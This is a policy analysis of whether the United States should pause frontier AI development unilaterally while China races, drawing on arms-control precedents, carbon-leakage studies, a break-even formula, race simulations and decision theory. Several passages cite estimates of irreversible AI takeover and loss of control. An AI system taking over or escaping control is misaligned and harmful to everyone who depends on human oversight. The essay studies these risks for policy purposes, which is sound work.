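The most discouraging precedent for a one-sided pause is the American renunciation of biological weapons, which President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

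The Soviet Union sped up after the United States stopped, and it cheated on a treaty that provided for no inspections. Part of the reason was that Soviet officials doubted the Americans had really stopped. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat and historian, has written that the FBI added to these doubts by feeding Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret American programme. A government that wants its AI pause to influence Beijing would have to let outsiders check that it has really paused.

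However, Nixon gave up very little. His advisers thought biological weapons added almost nothing to America's nuclear deterrent, and the huge Soviet programme never gave Moscow power over the United States. Advanced AI would be far more useful, so a rival is more likely to race and falling behind is more dangerous. AI development is harder to hide in one respect, because a large data centre is easier to find than a laboratory disguised as a vaccine plant. But inspectors outside the building can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers.

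The nuclear test moratorium is more encouraging. It began in March 1958, when the Soviet Union, having just finished a series of tests, unilaterally announced that it would conduct no more. The United States and Britain kept testing through the summer, but in August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn, but by early November all three countries had stopped. The moratorium lasted almost three years without a treaty.

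This is the closest precedent for Barnett and Scher's idea of halting at home first and negotiating afterwards. It is hard to know how much the Soviet announcement influenced the outcome, because the public was already alarmed about radioactive fallout and a conference of experts in Geneva had just concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. A democracy can also decline to follow a rival that stops. When Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests unilaterally in 1985, the United States kept testing, and he ended the halt after about 18 months.

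The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 nuclear tests in about two months, including the largest bomb ever tested. Nikita Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists of the decision in July. The United States tested underground within two weeks but resumed atmospheric tests only the following April. Because the Soviet Union had stayed ready to restart and the United States had not, the Soviets gained a lead of nearly eight months in atmospheric testing. This suggests that a country leading in AI should keep its research teams and data centres together during a pause, so that it can resume quickly if its rival does.

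The comparison with nuclear testing is weaker on detection and on what each side stood to lose. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere scatter radioactive debris that other countries can collect, so neither side could cheat on a large scale without being noticed, but training a model leaves no such trace. Both superpowers also already had enough warheads to deter an attack, so missing a few tests threatened neither. A country eight months behind in AI, however, might see an American pause as its one chance to take the lead.

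The third case involved no arms race. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, though the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten of them. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review process.

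Related work continued abroad. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, for example, kept building hybrid bat coronaviruses. Some of the money for this work was American, because the National Institutes of Health decided it fell outside the pause. Scientists still disagree about whether those experiments were gain-of-function research. They had started before the pause began in October 2014, so they show that similar work can continue abroad during a national pause, but not that the pause drove it there. There seems to be no reliable count of experiments that moved.

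This case is weak evidence of how a rival government would respond, since none stood to gain much by overtaking the Americans. It is more useful as a warning about pauses that cover too little. The pause applied only to work that Washington paid for, and an AI pause that applied only to training on American soil would leave a similar gap for companies that rent chips abroad. Virus research also needs far less equipment than frontier AI, so it should be easier to move abroad. But nobody was earning billions of dollars from it, so there was less pressure to move it.

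### How much carbon moves

Climate policy is the one field in which economists have estimated the size of displacement. When some countries restrict emissions, factories may move to countries that don't. Lower demand for coal and oil also makes them cheaper, so other countries burn more. The carbon leakage rate is the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut in the countries that acted. At a rate of 14 per cent, a country that cuts 100 tonnes causes 14 extra tonnes abroad, and global emissions still fall by 86 tonnes.

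*Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) combined 25 studies of leakage, the share of emissions cuts offset by increases abroad. Most estimates lay between 5 and 25 per cent, and a charge on the carbon content of imports lowered the average to 6 per cent. These figures come from economic models, and studies of actual policies have had mixed results. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had moved emissions abroad, but Europe's carbon price was low for much of that time and exposed industries received free permits. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) found that countries bound by the Kyoto Protocol imported about 8 per cent more carbon in goods from countries that weren't.

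Leakage of 5 to 25 per cent is much less than people often fear when a country acts alone. That range is a fair guide to one part of the displacement effect, the movement of companies and investment, though software and rented computing power can cross a border more easily than a cement works. Import charges are also roughly comparable to chip controls, since both reduce what a country gains by staying outside the agreement.

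The comparison with carbon leakage fails if it matters which country is ahead. A tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so only the total matters. In AI the lead may matter too, and a rival can take it even if no researchers or chips move. Suppose China keeps pace with the United States today but would advance at only 53 per cent of that speed once it had nothing left to copy. An American halt would then stop American progress and eventually slow China's. China would still be in the lead, even though the leakage rate, measured as economists measure it for carbon, would be minus 47 per cent, an excellent result for a climate policy.

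## When the loss of the lead outweighs the gain in safety

If China kept racing, a one-sided pause would make American systems safer but also make China more likely to end up ahead. A short formula gives the largest chance of losing the lead that is worth accepting for a given gain in safety.

### The break-even formula

Put every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is a good future and 1 is a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control over AI. Then let

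- r be the chance of catastrophe if democracies lead at full speed,
- r′ be the chance of catastrophe if they pause and keep the lead,
- q be the chance that the pause costs them the lead,
- s be the chance of catastrophe if China leads,
- a be the political harm of a Chinese lead that does not end in catastrophe.

If a is 0.3, living under a Chinese lead is as bad as facing a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. The expected loss if China leads is

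L = s + (1 − s) × a

The factor 1 − s is there because the political harm matters only if no catastrophe happens first.

Suppose that democracies are certain to keep the lead if they don't pause. Their expected loss at full speed is then r. If they pause, they face r′ when they keep the lead and L when they lose it, so the pause is better if

(1 − q) × r′ + q × L < r

Solving for q gives

q < (r − r′)/(L − r′)

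The top of the fraction, r, is the safety gained, and the bottom, L, is how much worse things get if the pause makes the democratic states lose the lead. If L is no larger than r, the pause helps even if that loss is certain.

### Two views

Reasonable people can reach very different conclusions, as two hypothetical views show. Someone with View A takes the danger of AI seriously, expects a pause to reduce it a good deal, and thinks a Chinese lead would be moderately bad. Someone with View B thinks AI is already fairly safe, expects a pause to add little safety, and fears Chinese power more.

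| | View A | View B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at full speed (r) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Risk after a pause (r′) | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Risk if China leads (s) | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Political harm (a) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss if China leads (L) | 0.475 | 0.54 |
| Break-even chance of losing the lead | 0.23 | 0.02 |

A pause is worthwhile if the chance that it makes democratic states lose the lead is below 23 per cent on View A, or below 2 per cent on View B.

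Almost all of this difference comes from the safety gain, which is eight percentage points on View A and one on View B. The greater fear of China in View B explains very little of it, because L is nearly the same in both columns. Swapping the two figures for L would lower View A's limit only from 23 to 19 per cent and raise View B's only from 2 to 2.3 per cent.

A low estimate of the danger also limits how much any pause can be worth. Even if a pause removed all of View B's 5 per cent risk, someone who holds that view could accept only a 9 per cent chance of losing the lead. So two people can argue at length about China when they really disagree about whether AI is dangerous and whether a pause would help.

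Political harm still matters a great deal at the extremes. With View A's other numbers, the limit is 62 per cent if a Chinese lead does no political harm and 9 per cent if it is as bad as catastrophe, which is roughly how Bessent describes it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of falling behind a rival could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. For example, an official might see a Chinese lead as equal to catastrophe and think a pause would cut the risk to 10 per cent but carry a one-in-five chance of losing the lead. Under the formula, that official should keep racing unless the risk at full speed is above 28 per cent. With View A's figure for L, that threshold falls to 17.5 per cent.

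A government controls q mainly through the length of the pause. If it thinks China's catch-up time is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 12 months, the pause could last about 7.4 months under View A and about 6.1 under View B, provided that pauses of these lengths still produced the assumed gain in safety. If the catch-up time could be anywhere from zero to 12 months, the limits fall to 2.7 months and about a week. Someone who can accept hardly any risk to the lead therefore needs an estimate of the shortest plausible catch-up time, since the average is not much use to them.

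### How much safety a pause buys

The safety gain influences the answer most, but there is very little evidence about its size. People publish estimates of the danger fairly often, and Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* collects them from surveys and individuals. But the formula depends on how much a pause would change that danger, which few people estimate.

In an example from August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 per cent if the United States went at full speed, and at around 40 per cent if outside assessors capped the risk companies could take while the country stayed ahead of China. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports less hopeful estimates for the group's *AI 2040* scenario by Lifland, a member of the group, who put the takeover risk at 75 per cent in a race and 55 per cent with domestic regulation.

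Other members disagree more about the level of risk than about the gain in safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, puts the risk at 90 per cent in a race and roughly 70 per cent if the leading laboratory spends part of its lead on safety. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the scenario, puts it at 45 and about 20 per cent. The gain is therefore about 20 points for Kokotajlo and about 25 for Greenblatt. If these figures are used for r and r′, a Chinese system is assumed to be as dangerous as an American one built at full speed, and political harm is set at 0.3, Kokotajlo could accept up to an 87 per cent chance of losing the lead, and Greenblatt up to 60 per cent. Kokotajlo's limit is higher despite the smaller gain because he expects a race to end in catastrophe anyway, so he has little to lose by falling behind.

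These estimates are personal judgments, and Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. They also depend on how much time a pause gives for safety work. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) put the takeover risk at 7 per cent with about ten years for safety work and 75 per cent with almost no safety effort. A one-sided pause would last months, so it could achieve only part of that reduction.

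There is a reasonable argument that a pause would bring at least some gain in safety. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple model in which safety research extends the range of capability that developers can handle safely, while other AI research pushes capability towards the edge of that range. Racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. It also wastes much of the research that is done, because a test that finds a model dangerous is of little use to a developer who can't stop without falling behind.

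The gain in safety is harder to estimate because, as Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan examines what it would take to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling of about 1 per cent while delaying AI by no more than a year. In the paper's scenario, the most advanced model would pose 57 times the permitted risk without protection, so safety research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If developers put all their compute into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17. They would have 30 months, counting 18 of development at full speed and 12 of delay. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both limits.

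### What the formula leaves out

The United States could lose the lead without pausing, through theft or a change in export policy. If the chance of that is b, the break-even limit shrinks to (1 − b) times its previous value, because safer American systems do no good in the cases where China overtakes anyway. With a 30 per cent chance, View A's limit falls from 23 to 16 per cent. But if laboratories used the pause to improve their security, the pause could make losing the lead less likely, and q could even be negative.

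The formula also assumes that an American lead would do no political harm, but Kokotajlo disagrees. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2026, he ranks concentration of power as the second greatest danger of superintelligence, after loss of control, because one to three companies could take over most jobs while choosing their AI's values in private. Lifland's estimates reflect a similar worry. He gives a race a 25 per cent chance of avoiding an AI takeover but only a 10 per cent chance of a great future. If an American lead carried a political harm of 0.1, View A's limit would rise from 23 to 27 per cent, because the lead would be less valuable.

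The risks r′ and s are not fixed either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a simplified AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they responded to their opponent's last move. Players in a game have much less at stake than governments, but the result fits Shulman's argument about slack. A pause that left the United States barely ahead might reduce its risk to only 16 per cent instead of 12, which would cut View A's limit to 13 per cent. If the United States lost the lead, American developers would be tempted to cut corners to catch up, so L would have to include the danger from their systems as well as China's.

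Customers would also have to wait for better AI, a loss the formula does not count. In the scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the plan that meets both limits with the smallest loss at the assumed productivity puts all compute into safety for 7.5 months, then does the development it would otherwise have done. Customers lose 4.1 per cent of the value of the service they would have received over five years. That seems a modest loss if the danger is anything like what either view assumes.

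### A simulation with a racing rival

The formula counts the danger from only one country's systems at a time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan simulates both countries at once, with a follower that races throughout. The simulation starts with AI that automates the engineering work of building AI and ends with AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. At full speed, the leader gets from the first to the second in 18 months. The inputs are illustrative. The catch-up time is 12 months, as before, and the leader's 75 per cent risk at full speed comes from the AI Futures Project's example.

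In the model, each country faces some danger every month just from running its current AI, and more from each step up to a stronger one. Safety research reduces both:

monthly danger = (danger from running the current AI + danger per step × speed) × e^(−K)

K is the country's stock of safety knowledge. At full speed, the leader uses half its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A year of safety research at that rate cuts the danger of every later model by about 64 per cent. The follower learns half as fast.

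This gives the following chances that either country causes a catastrophe. The last column drops the assumption that the danger ends once either country finishes. Small differences in the sums are due to rounding.

| Leader's policy | Total (%) | From leader (%) | From follower (%) | Total if both run to completion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80 | 67 | 13 | 99 |
| 12-month pause, freed compute to safety | 29 | 19 | 10 | 94 |
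| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71 | 53 | 18 | 96 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97 | 49 | 47 | 99 |
| Lag on the models used in research | 87 | 51 | 36 | 97 |
| A quarter of compute to safety, no slowdown | 57 | 41 | 16 | 99 |

Two pauses of equal length can have very different results, depending on how the leader uses its compute. If the leader moves its capability research compute into safety, safety gets 55 per cent of the total and learning runs at about 2.2 times its usual speed. A year of this kind of pause cuts the danger of later models by about 89 per cent. If all the compute goes to customers, learning falls to half its usual speed, and a year's pause cuts the danger by only about 40 per cent. Even a leader that never slowed down but moved compute from customers to safety would do better than one that paused and did no dedicated safety research.

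Regulators face a problem because the less useful pause is easier to enforce. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers as a simple first measure. It would like to allow safety research too, but doubts that a regulator could reliably distinguish that from capability research.

The year-long pause with safety research also uses up the entire lead, since the follower catches up just as the year ends. If China needed only eight months to catch up, as the compute figures suggest, the leader would have to restart sooner. Eight months of intensive safety research would cut the danger of later models by about 77 per cent, leaving roughly twice as much danger as a full year would. If better security halved the rate at which the follower copied the leader's work, the leader could pause for about 15 months, and the total risk would fall to 18 per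 cent.

### Why a ceiling and a lag make things worse

A risk ceiling limits how much danger the leader may create each month. A lag requires the leader to do its research with models that are some months old. With no rival, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 65 per cent, and the lag lowers it to 68 per cent. With a rival racing, the ceiling raises the total risk from 80 to 97 per cent, and the lag raises it to 87 per cent, even though the leader stays ahead throughout.

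The ceiling and the lag have this effect because they slow the leader late. At full speed, AI takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three to cover the second. That second half accounts for three quarters of the danger. A ceiling has little effect while models are weak, then holds the leader back just as they become dangerous. The leader spends extra months running a very capable model, while the follower uses those months to reach the same range with much less safety knowledge. The follower's share of the risk rises from 13 points to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the lag.

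A pause at the start avoids most of this. The follower's AI is not yet dangerous by the model's definition, and the follower can copy only the leader's early work. The leader's chips also quadruple during the year, so after restarting, the leader moves quickly through the dangerous range before the follower gets far into it.

The AI Futures Project had recommended the opposite, with most of the slowdown coming late, when mistakes do more damage and AI is more useful for safety research. It considered a well-run risk ceiling the best policy, but said that spending time at lower capability might be better if laboratories couldn't prevent theft and distillation. It would also relax the ceiling if China sped up, whereas the simulation's ceiling is fixed. The 97 per cent figure is therefore a good argument against a rigid ceiling, but a weaker one against a flexible ceiling.

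Amodei's proposed speed limit is a kind of lag, but at 60 to 90 days it should give a follower much less time to catch up than the nine months in the AI Futures Project's example. His plan would allow a longer wait as models became more dangerous, though, and lengthening it could have the effect Gan describes if China didn't do the same.

### If the first arrival does not end the danger

The pause looks so good in the simulation largely because of the assumption that once either country builds AI that surpasses the best experts, the danger from both countries ends, for example because the winner steps in to stop the other. Gan states that this is an assumption, not a result of the model.

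Without this assumption, the follower continues until it finishes too, and the total risk of catastrophe is 99 per cent in a race and 94 per cent with the 12-month pause. The follower's own chance of causing a catastrophe is about 96 per cent in the race because it builds safety knowledge so slowly, and an American pause can do little to reduce that. If the assumption is 50 per cent likely to be right, the total risk is about 90 per cent in a race and 62 per cent with the pause.

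Making the follower safer matters far more in this case. If the follower learned as fast as the leader does at full speed, the risk with the pause would fall from 94 to 62 per cent. If it kept its slower programme but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would fall to 47 per cent. In a race, either change would leave the risk at 94 per cent. A pause and shared safety research therefore achieve much more together than either alone. This is a strong reason to publish safety methods that do not also make AI more capable.

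The assumption is also uncomfortable for supporters of a pause, because a winner that can stop everyone else from building advanced AI has the kind of decisive advantage that makes a Chinese victory most frightening. Anyone who relies on the 29 per cent should therefore also assume a high political harm from losing. Those who agree with Arbel and Tokson that leads are short-lived can assume less political harm, but they should expect the danger from the follower to continue after the leader finishes.

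The speed of progress also matters. If the leader needs 36 months at full speed instead of 18, racing carries a risk of 87 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the best 12-month pause, even if the danger ends at the first arrival. At this slower pace, the best pause no longer starts immediately but almost 15 months in.

Gan's percentages count only catastrophes, so a future in which China wins safely counts as a success. The formula can include the political harm of that outcome as a, on a scale where a catastrophe is 1. In the simulation, the follower overtakes the leader during the pause that sends all compute to customers. If that became a lasting Chinese lead, the expected loss would be 0.71 + 0.29 × a, compared with 0.80 for the race, so the pause would do more harm than good if a were above 0.31. The pause would be barely acceptable under View A, where a is 0.3, and unacceptable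 under View B, where a is 0.5.

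## How to decide when the sign of a pause is uncertain

The break-even formula gives a different answer for each view of the danger, so a government that is unsure which view is right needs some way to combine them. Suppose it puts the chance that a pause costs it the lead at 10 per cent. That is within View A's limit of 23 per cent but well above View B's limit of 2 per cent. These are the expected losses, on the scale where a catastrophe counts as 1:

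| | Full speed | Pause | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| View A | 0.20 | 0.1555 | 0.0445 better |
| View B | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 worse |

The two views disagree about the sign of the pause, meaning whether it does good or harm on balance. The usual way to settle this is to give each view a weight and take the average. If View A gets a weight of w, the pause has the lower expected loss when

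w × 0.0445 > (1 − w) × 0.04

which requires w to be above about 47 per cent. At equal weights the pause wins narrowly, with an expected loss of 0.123 against 0.125. With only 40 per cent on View A, full speed wins, with 0.110 against 0.116. The decision can therefore turn on whether View A deserves 45 per cent or 50, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that.

### Why someone might not name a single weight

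Some philosophers think that a careful person in this position should have an imprecise credence, which is a set of probability assignments instead of just one. They might, for instance, give View A a probability of anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent and decline to narrow the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* notes that such models have a long history and that interest in them is growing.

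*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) explains when they might be needed. Helping an old lady across the road could, through a long chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a dictator, but so could not helping her. These possibilities are equally plausible, so they cancel out. Decisions are harder under what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where we have some reason to think one action will have systematically better consequences, some reason to think the other will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes malaria bednets. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Those arguments aren't symmetric, so we can't assume they are equally strong.

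A one-sided pause has the same structure. It gives safety researchers time now, but it also brings the rival closer, which may leave less time for safety later. There is no good reference class. The nuclear test moratorium and the renunciation of biological weapons each resemble an AI pause only in part, and they support different conclusions. The models also conflict, with the AI Futures Project expecting China to need about a year to catch up and the compute figures suggesting seven to nine months. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) argues that a precise probability greatly understates our uncertainty when the evidence is this incomplete and equivocal.

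Having an imprecise credence is different from thinking that two options are equally good. Suppose engineers made the pause slightly safer, lowering its expected loss by 0.005 on both views. The break-even weight on View A would fall from 47 to 41 per cent. A government that gave View A a weight of exactly 47 per cent would now favour the pause. For a government whose weight ranges from 30 to 70 per cent, the sign would remain unclear because 41 per cent is still inside that range.

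People often treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In a problem that Mogensen takes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single estimate of the number of black balls fits both choices, because the first implies fewer than 30 and the second implies more than 30. This is a common response to missing information, though that doesn't prove it is reasonable.

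### The case for a best guess

Greaves grants that a simpler answer may be right, in which each of us settles on our own probabilities by whatever means we have and then chooses the option with the best expected value. Lewis (2023) defends an answer of this sort in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treating the problem as one of fragile credences. Someone who gives View A 50 per cent has a real estimate, but should expect it to change a lot as they learn more. A 50 per cent credence that a fair coin will land heads is not fragile in this way. Fragility would explain why the choice feels so uncomfortable, and it is a reason to look for more evidence before deciding.

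A common argument for a single estimate is that we have to choose anyway. A government that declines to pause acts as if View A deserved less than 47 per cent, whatever it believes. DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, attributes an argument of this kind to Soares and replies that being forced to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to think one option has better consequences. DiGiovanni also answers Lewis and Shulman, who think precise estimates lead to better decisions in practice. Checking this requires a standard for which decisions were better, and DiGiovanni thinks any such standard already assumes precise probabilities.

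That reply seems weaker for some parts of the pause question than for others. Analysts can forecast how far behind Chinese models will be next year, and anyone can score those forecasts afterward. If a forecaster has a good record on such questions, their precise numbers deserve some trust. Nobody has a record of forecasting the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a precise figure for that is much harder to defend.

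*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that it is far too early to conclude that we are truly clueless, which would mean that we couldn't form any reasonable judgment, however carefully we investigated. Someone who gives a range of 30 to 70 per cent isn't clueless in this sense, because new evidence could narrow the range. Defenders of a best guess and defenders of modest imprecision may therefore agree that the next step is to find out more, but they disagree about what to do if the decision can't wait.

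### What the decision rules recommend

Without a single probability for each outcome, a government can't simply choose the option with the best expected value. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares six possible alternatives to that rule and shows with a small numerical example that they can lead to different choices.

Maximality, one of the more permissive rules, excludes an option only if some other option does better on every assignment in the set. The pause does better on View A and full speed does better on View B, so maximality permits both. Mogensen finds the rule attractive because it doesn't require a preference that the evidence doesn't support. Greaves also considers a much stricter rule, which permits an option only if no other option does better on any assignment. That rule would permit neither the pause nor full speed, so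 it can't guide a government that has to choose one of them.

Maximality can go wrong when decisions come one after another. Mogensen describes two bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. Bet A pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, while Bet B pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if your credence in the claim runs from 30 to 70 per cent, maximality lets you turn down each bet, because each has a negative expected value somewhere in that range. Similarly, a government that considered a slowdown, tighter security and chip controls one at a time could reject each for its own risks, even if adopting all three would have been better on either view.

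*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* raises another problem. The verdict can depend on the most extreme assignments in the set, whose inclusion is also the most arbitrary. Maximality requires the pause if a government's weight on View A runs from 48 to 80 per cent, but permits either the pause or full speed if the range starts at 46 per cent. Nobody could defend the boundary of their own uncertainty precisely enough to justify one range over the other.

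Other rules do rank the two options. A worst-case rule, Γ-maximin, compares each option's highest expected loss on any view. That loss is 0.20 for full speed and 0.1555 for the pause, so the pause is better under this rule. However, both figures come from View A, so View B doesn't affect the result. Mogensen objects that rationality surely doesn't require such pessimism, even if it allows it.

*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a reply to DiGiovanni, applies a different worst-case rule to an AI pause and finds a tie between pausing and not pausing. In the worst case without a pause, developers deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the problem. In the worst case with a pause, reckless developers build such a system anyway, and responsible ones release everything they have held back at once when the pause ends. The essay compares how bad these outcomes are without considering how likely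 they are. Catastrophe is possible under almost any AI policy, so this version of the rule will nearly always produce a tie.

A regret rule compares each option with the best choice the government could have made if it had known which view was right. Full speed has a regret of 0.0445 if View A is right, and the pause has a regret of 0.04 if View B is right. Choosing the smaller regret narrowly favours the pause.

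These verdicts depend heavily on the numbers. The regret rule favours full speed once the chance of losing the lead passes 10.5 per cent. If China's catch-up time is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 12 months, a 10 per cent chance corresponds to a pause of 6.6 months, and a pause about one day longer would reverse the verdict. Adding a third view that shares View B's estimate of the danger but treats a Chinese lead as being as bad as catastrophe would also reverse it, because the largest regret from pausing would then be 0.086. The worst-case rule is less sensitive, but it would also favour full speed if the government thought the chance of losing the lead might be as high as 25 per cent, since the pause would then have an expected loss of 0.209 on View A.

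### An option that is better on both views

The government may be able to avoid the problem by changing the option. Suppose milder pacing has only a 1 per cent chance of costing the lead. It also does less for safety than the pause, cutting the risk to 0.15 on View A and 0.044 on View B. The expected losses are then:

| | Full speed | Pause | Milder pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| View A | 0.200 | 0.156 | 0.153 |
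| View B | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.049 |

Pacing has the lowest expected loss on both views because it keeps about 60 per cent of the pause's gain in safety with a tenth of the risk to the lead. Maximality, the worst-case rule and the regret rule therefore all select it, and so does a single estimate, however the two views are weighted.

A compromise between the pause and full speed doesn't always have this property. Suppose one has an expected loss of 0.18 on View A and 0.072 on View B. Its loss is roughly halfway between those of the other two options on each view, and it isn't the best choice at any weight. Maximality would still permit it, because neither the pause nor full speed beats it on both views. E-admissibility, another rule that Troffaes compares, would reject it, because that rule permits an option only if it is best on at least one probability assignment in the set. Whatever weight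 each view gets, a policy that splits the difference between the two camps may therefore be worse than at least one camp's own proposal.

Pacing would still be useful if it were slightly less effective. If it cut the risk on View A only to 0.16, its expected loss would be 0.163, and the pause would again be better on that view. Maximality would then permit both the pause and pacing but rule out full speed, because pacing still beats it on both views. Mogensen notes that under maximality, a new option can rule out one that was previously permitted, even if it doesn't beat every other option.

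Governments could also improve the pause itself. If better security and a plan for restarting quickly cut the chance of losing the lead from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the pause would have an expected loss of 0.124 on View A and 0.045 on View B, which is better than pacing on both views. *From Cluelessness to Clarity* similarly recommends that, when its rule produces a tie, people try to improve the worst case under each option before choosing, for example with testing and staged releases if development continues, or with agreements and safety rules if it stops.

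### Effects that neither view includes

On View A, pacing is better than full speed as long as the chance of losing the lead is below about 15 per cent. On View B, the limit is only 1.2 per cent, and the advantage of pacing is only about 0.001. Someone who shared View B's estimate of the danger but considered a Chinese lead as bad as catastrophe would reject even this mild version, because pacing would raise their expected loss from 0.050 to 0.054.

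An advantage of one part in a thousand is smaller than many effects that the calculation leaves out. New safety rules might entrench the largest companies, as Sacks suspects, or make the public trust untrustworthy AI systems. But a slower pace might prevent accidents that would have halted development for months. In Gan's simulations, adding a racing rival was enough to turn the monthly risk ceiling from helpful to harmful.

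DiGiovanni takes this worry much further, arguing that we can prefer one action to another on impartial grounds only if we have some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rank it higher. DiGiovanni thinks our understanding of the consequences is too coarse to give us such a reason for any pair of actions, partly because people who try to improve the distant future keep discovering considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions. On this argument, we would have no impartial reason to prefer milder pacing to full speed, or any other action to its alternatives.

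One reply, which DiGiovanni attributes to MacAskill and Soares, is that we should treat the unknown effects as cancelling out because we don't know which way they point. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing their direction doesn't make them exactly balanced. Discovering one new effect also tells us something about what the others may be like, which can upset the balance. *The Train to Arbitraryland* makes a milder criticism, that it is unclear where we should stop trusting our best guess and start suspending judgment.

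DiGiovanni's conclusion is about impartial altruism, which counts consequences for everyone, however distant in space and time. DiGiovanni accepts that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us. A government mainly concerned with keeping its own citizens alive and free over the next few decades has a narrower question to answer. It can't foresee everything, but much of what it needs to know is about chips, laboratories and rival governments, and it has some evidence about those.

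To test pacing on that narrower question, suppose it causes unmodelled harm that adds 0.005 to its expected loss on both views, five times its advantage on View B. Maximality would then permit full speed again. A government using a single estimate would still prefer pacing to full speed if it gave View A a probability above about 9 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the original pause. A government using the regret rule would still choose pacing, whose largest regret would be 0.004, about a tenth of that for the pause or full speed.

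With these numbers, pacing is therefore easily robustly positive if the phrase means a large benefit on one view and at most a small loss on the other. Even a very small hidden harm would disqualify it if the phrase means better on every reasonable view. The first standard is weaker but seems more sensible for a government, since hardly any policy could satisfy everyone who might reasonably disagree about AI. However, pacing meets that standard only if it really is mild. If a slowdown meant to carry a 1 per cent chance of losing the lead actually carried a 10 per cent chance, it would be slightly more harmful on View B than the pause, because it does less for safety.

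### Which facts would be worth most

The chance of losing the lead is probably the most useful thing to investigate. As it changes, so does the weight that View A needs before a single estimate favours the pause:

| Chance that the pause costs the lead | Weight needed on View A |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 15% | 71% |
| 20% | 91% |

If a pause has a 10 per cent chance of handing authoritarian rivals the lead, a government that can only narrow its weight on View A to between 30 and 70 per cent can't tell whether the pause would do more good than harm. It could decide without settling how dangerous AI is if it learned that the chance was below about 7 per cent, which would favour the pause, or above about 15 per cent, which would favour full speed.

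We can also calculate how much it helps to learn the chance of losing the lead before deciding. Suppose the government gives the two views equal weight and thinks this chance is equally likely to be 2 or 18 per cent. If it decides without knowing which, it pauses, with an expected loss of 0.123. If it finds out first, it pauses at 2 per cent and continues at 18, and its expected loss falls to 0.107. This information is most valuable to people who are undecided between the views, because someone fully convinced of View A would pause in either case and someone fully convinced of View B would gain nothing by pausing in either case.

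The next thing to learn is how much a pause would improve safety. If it would cut the risk on View A only to 0.17, pausing would do slight harm on that view too, and the two views would agree. Good news about safety research could not make them agree, because on View B even a perfectly effective pause would not justify a 10 per cent chance of losing the lead. To change the mind of someone with View B, researchers would have to show that AI is more dangerous than that person thinks, that a pause is less likely to lose the lead, or that a Chinese lead would do less harm.

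Settling the main dispute about AI risk would also help, but in this example it is worth slightly less than finding a better option. A government that gave the views equal weight, and could choose only between the pause and full speed, would have an expected loss of 0.123. Learning which view is right before deciding would reduce that to 0.103. Milder pacing would reduce it to 0.101 without that knowledge.

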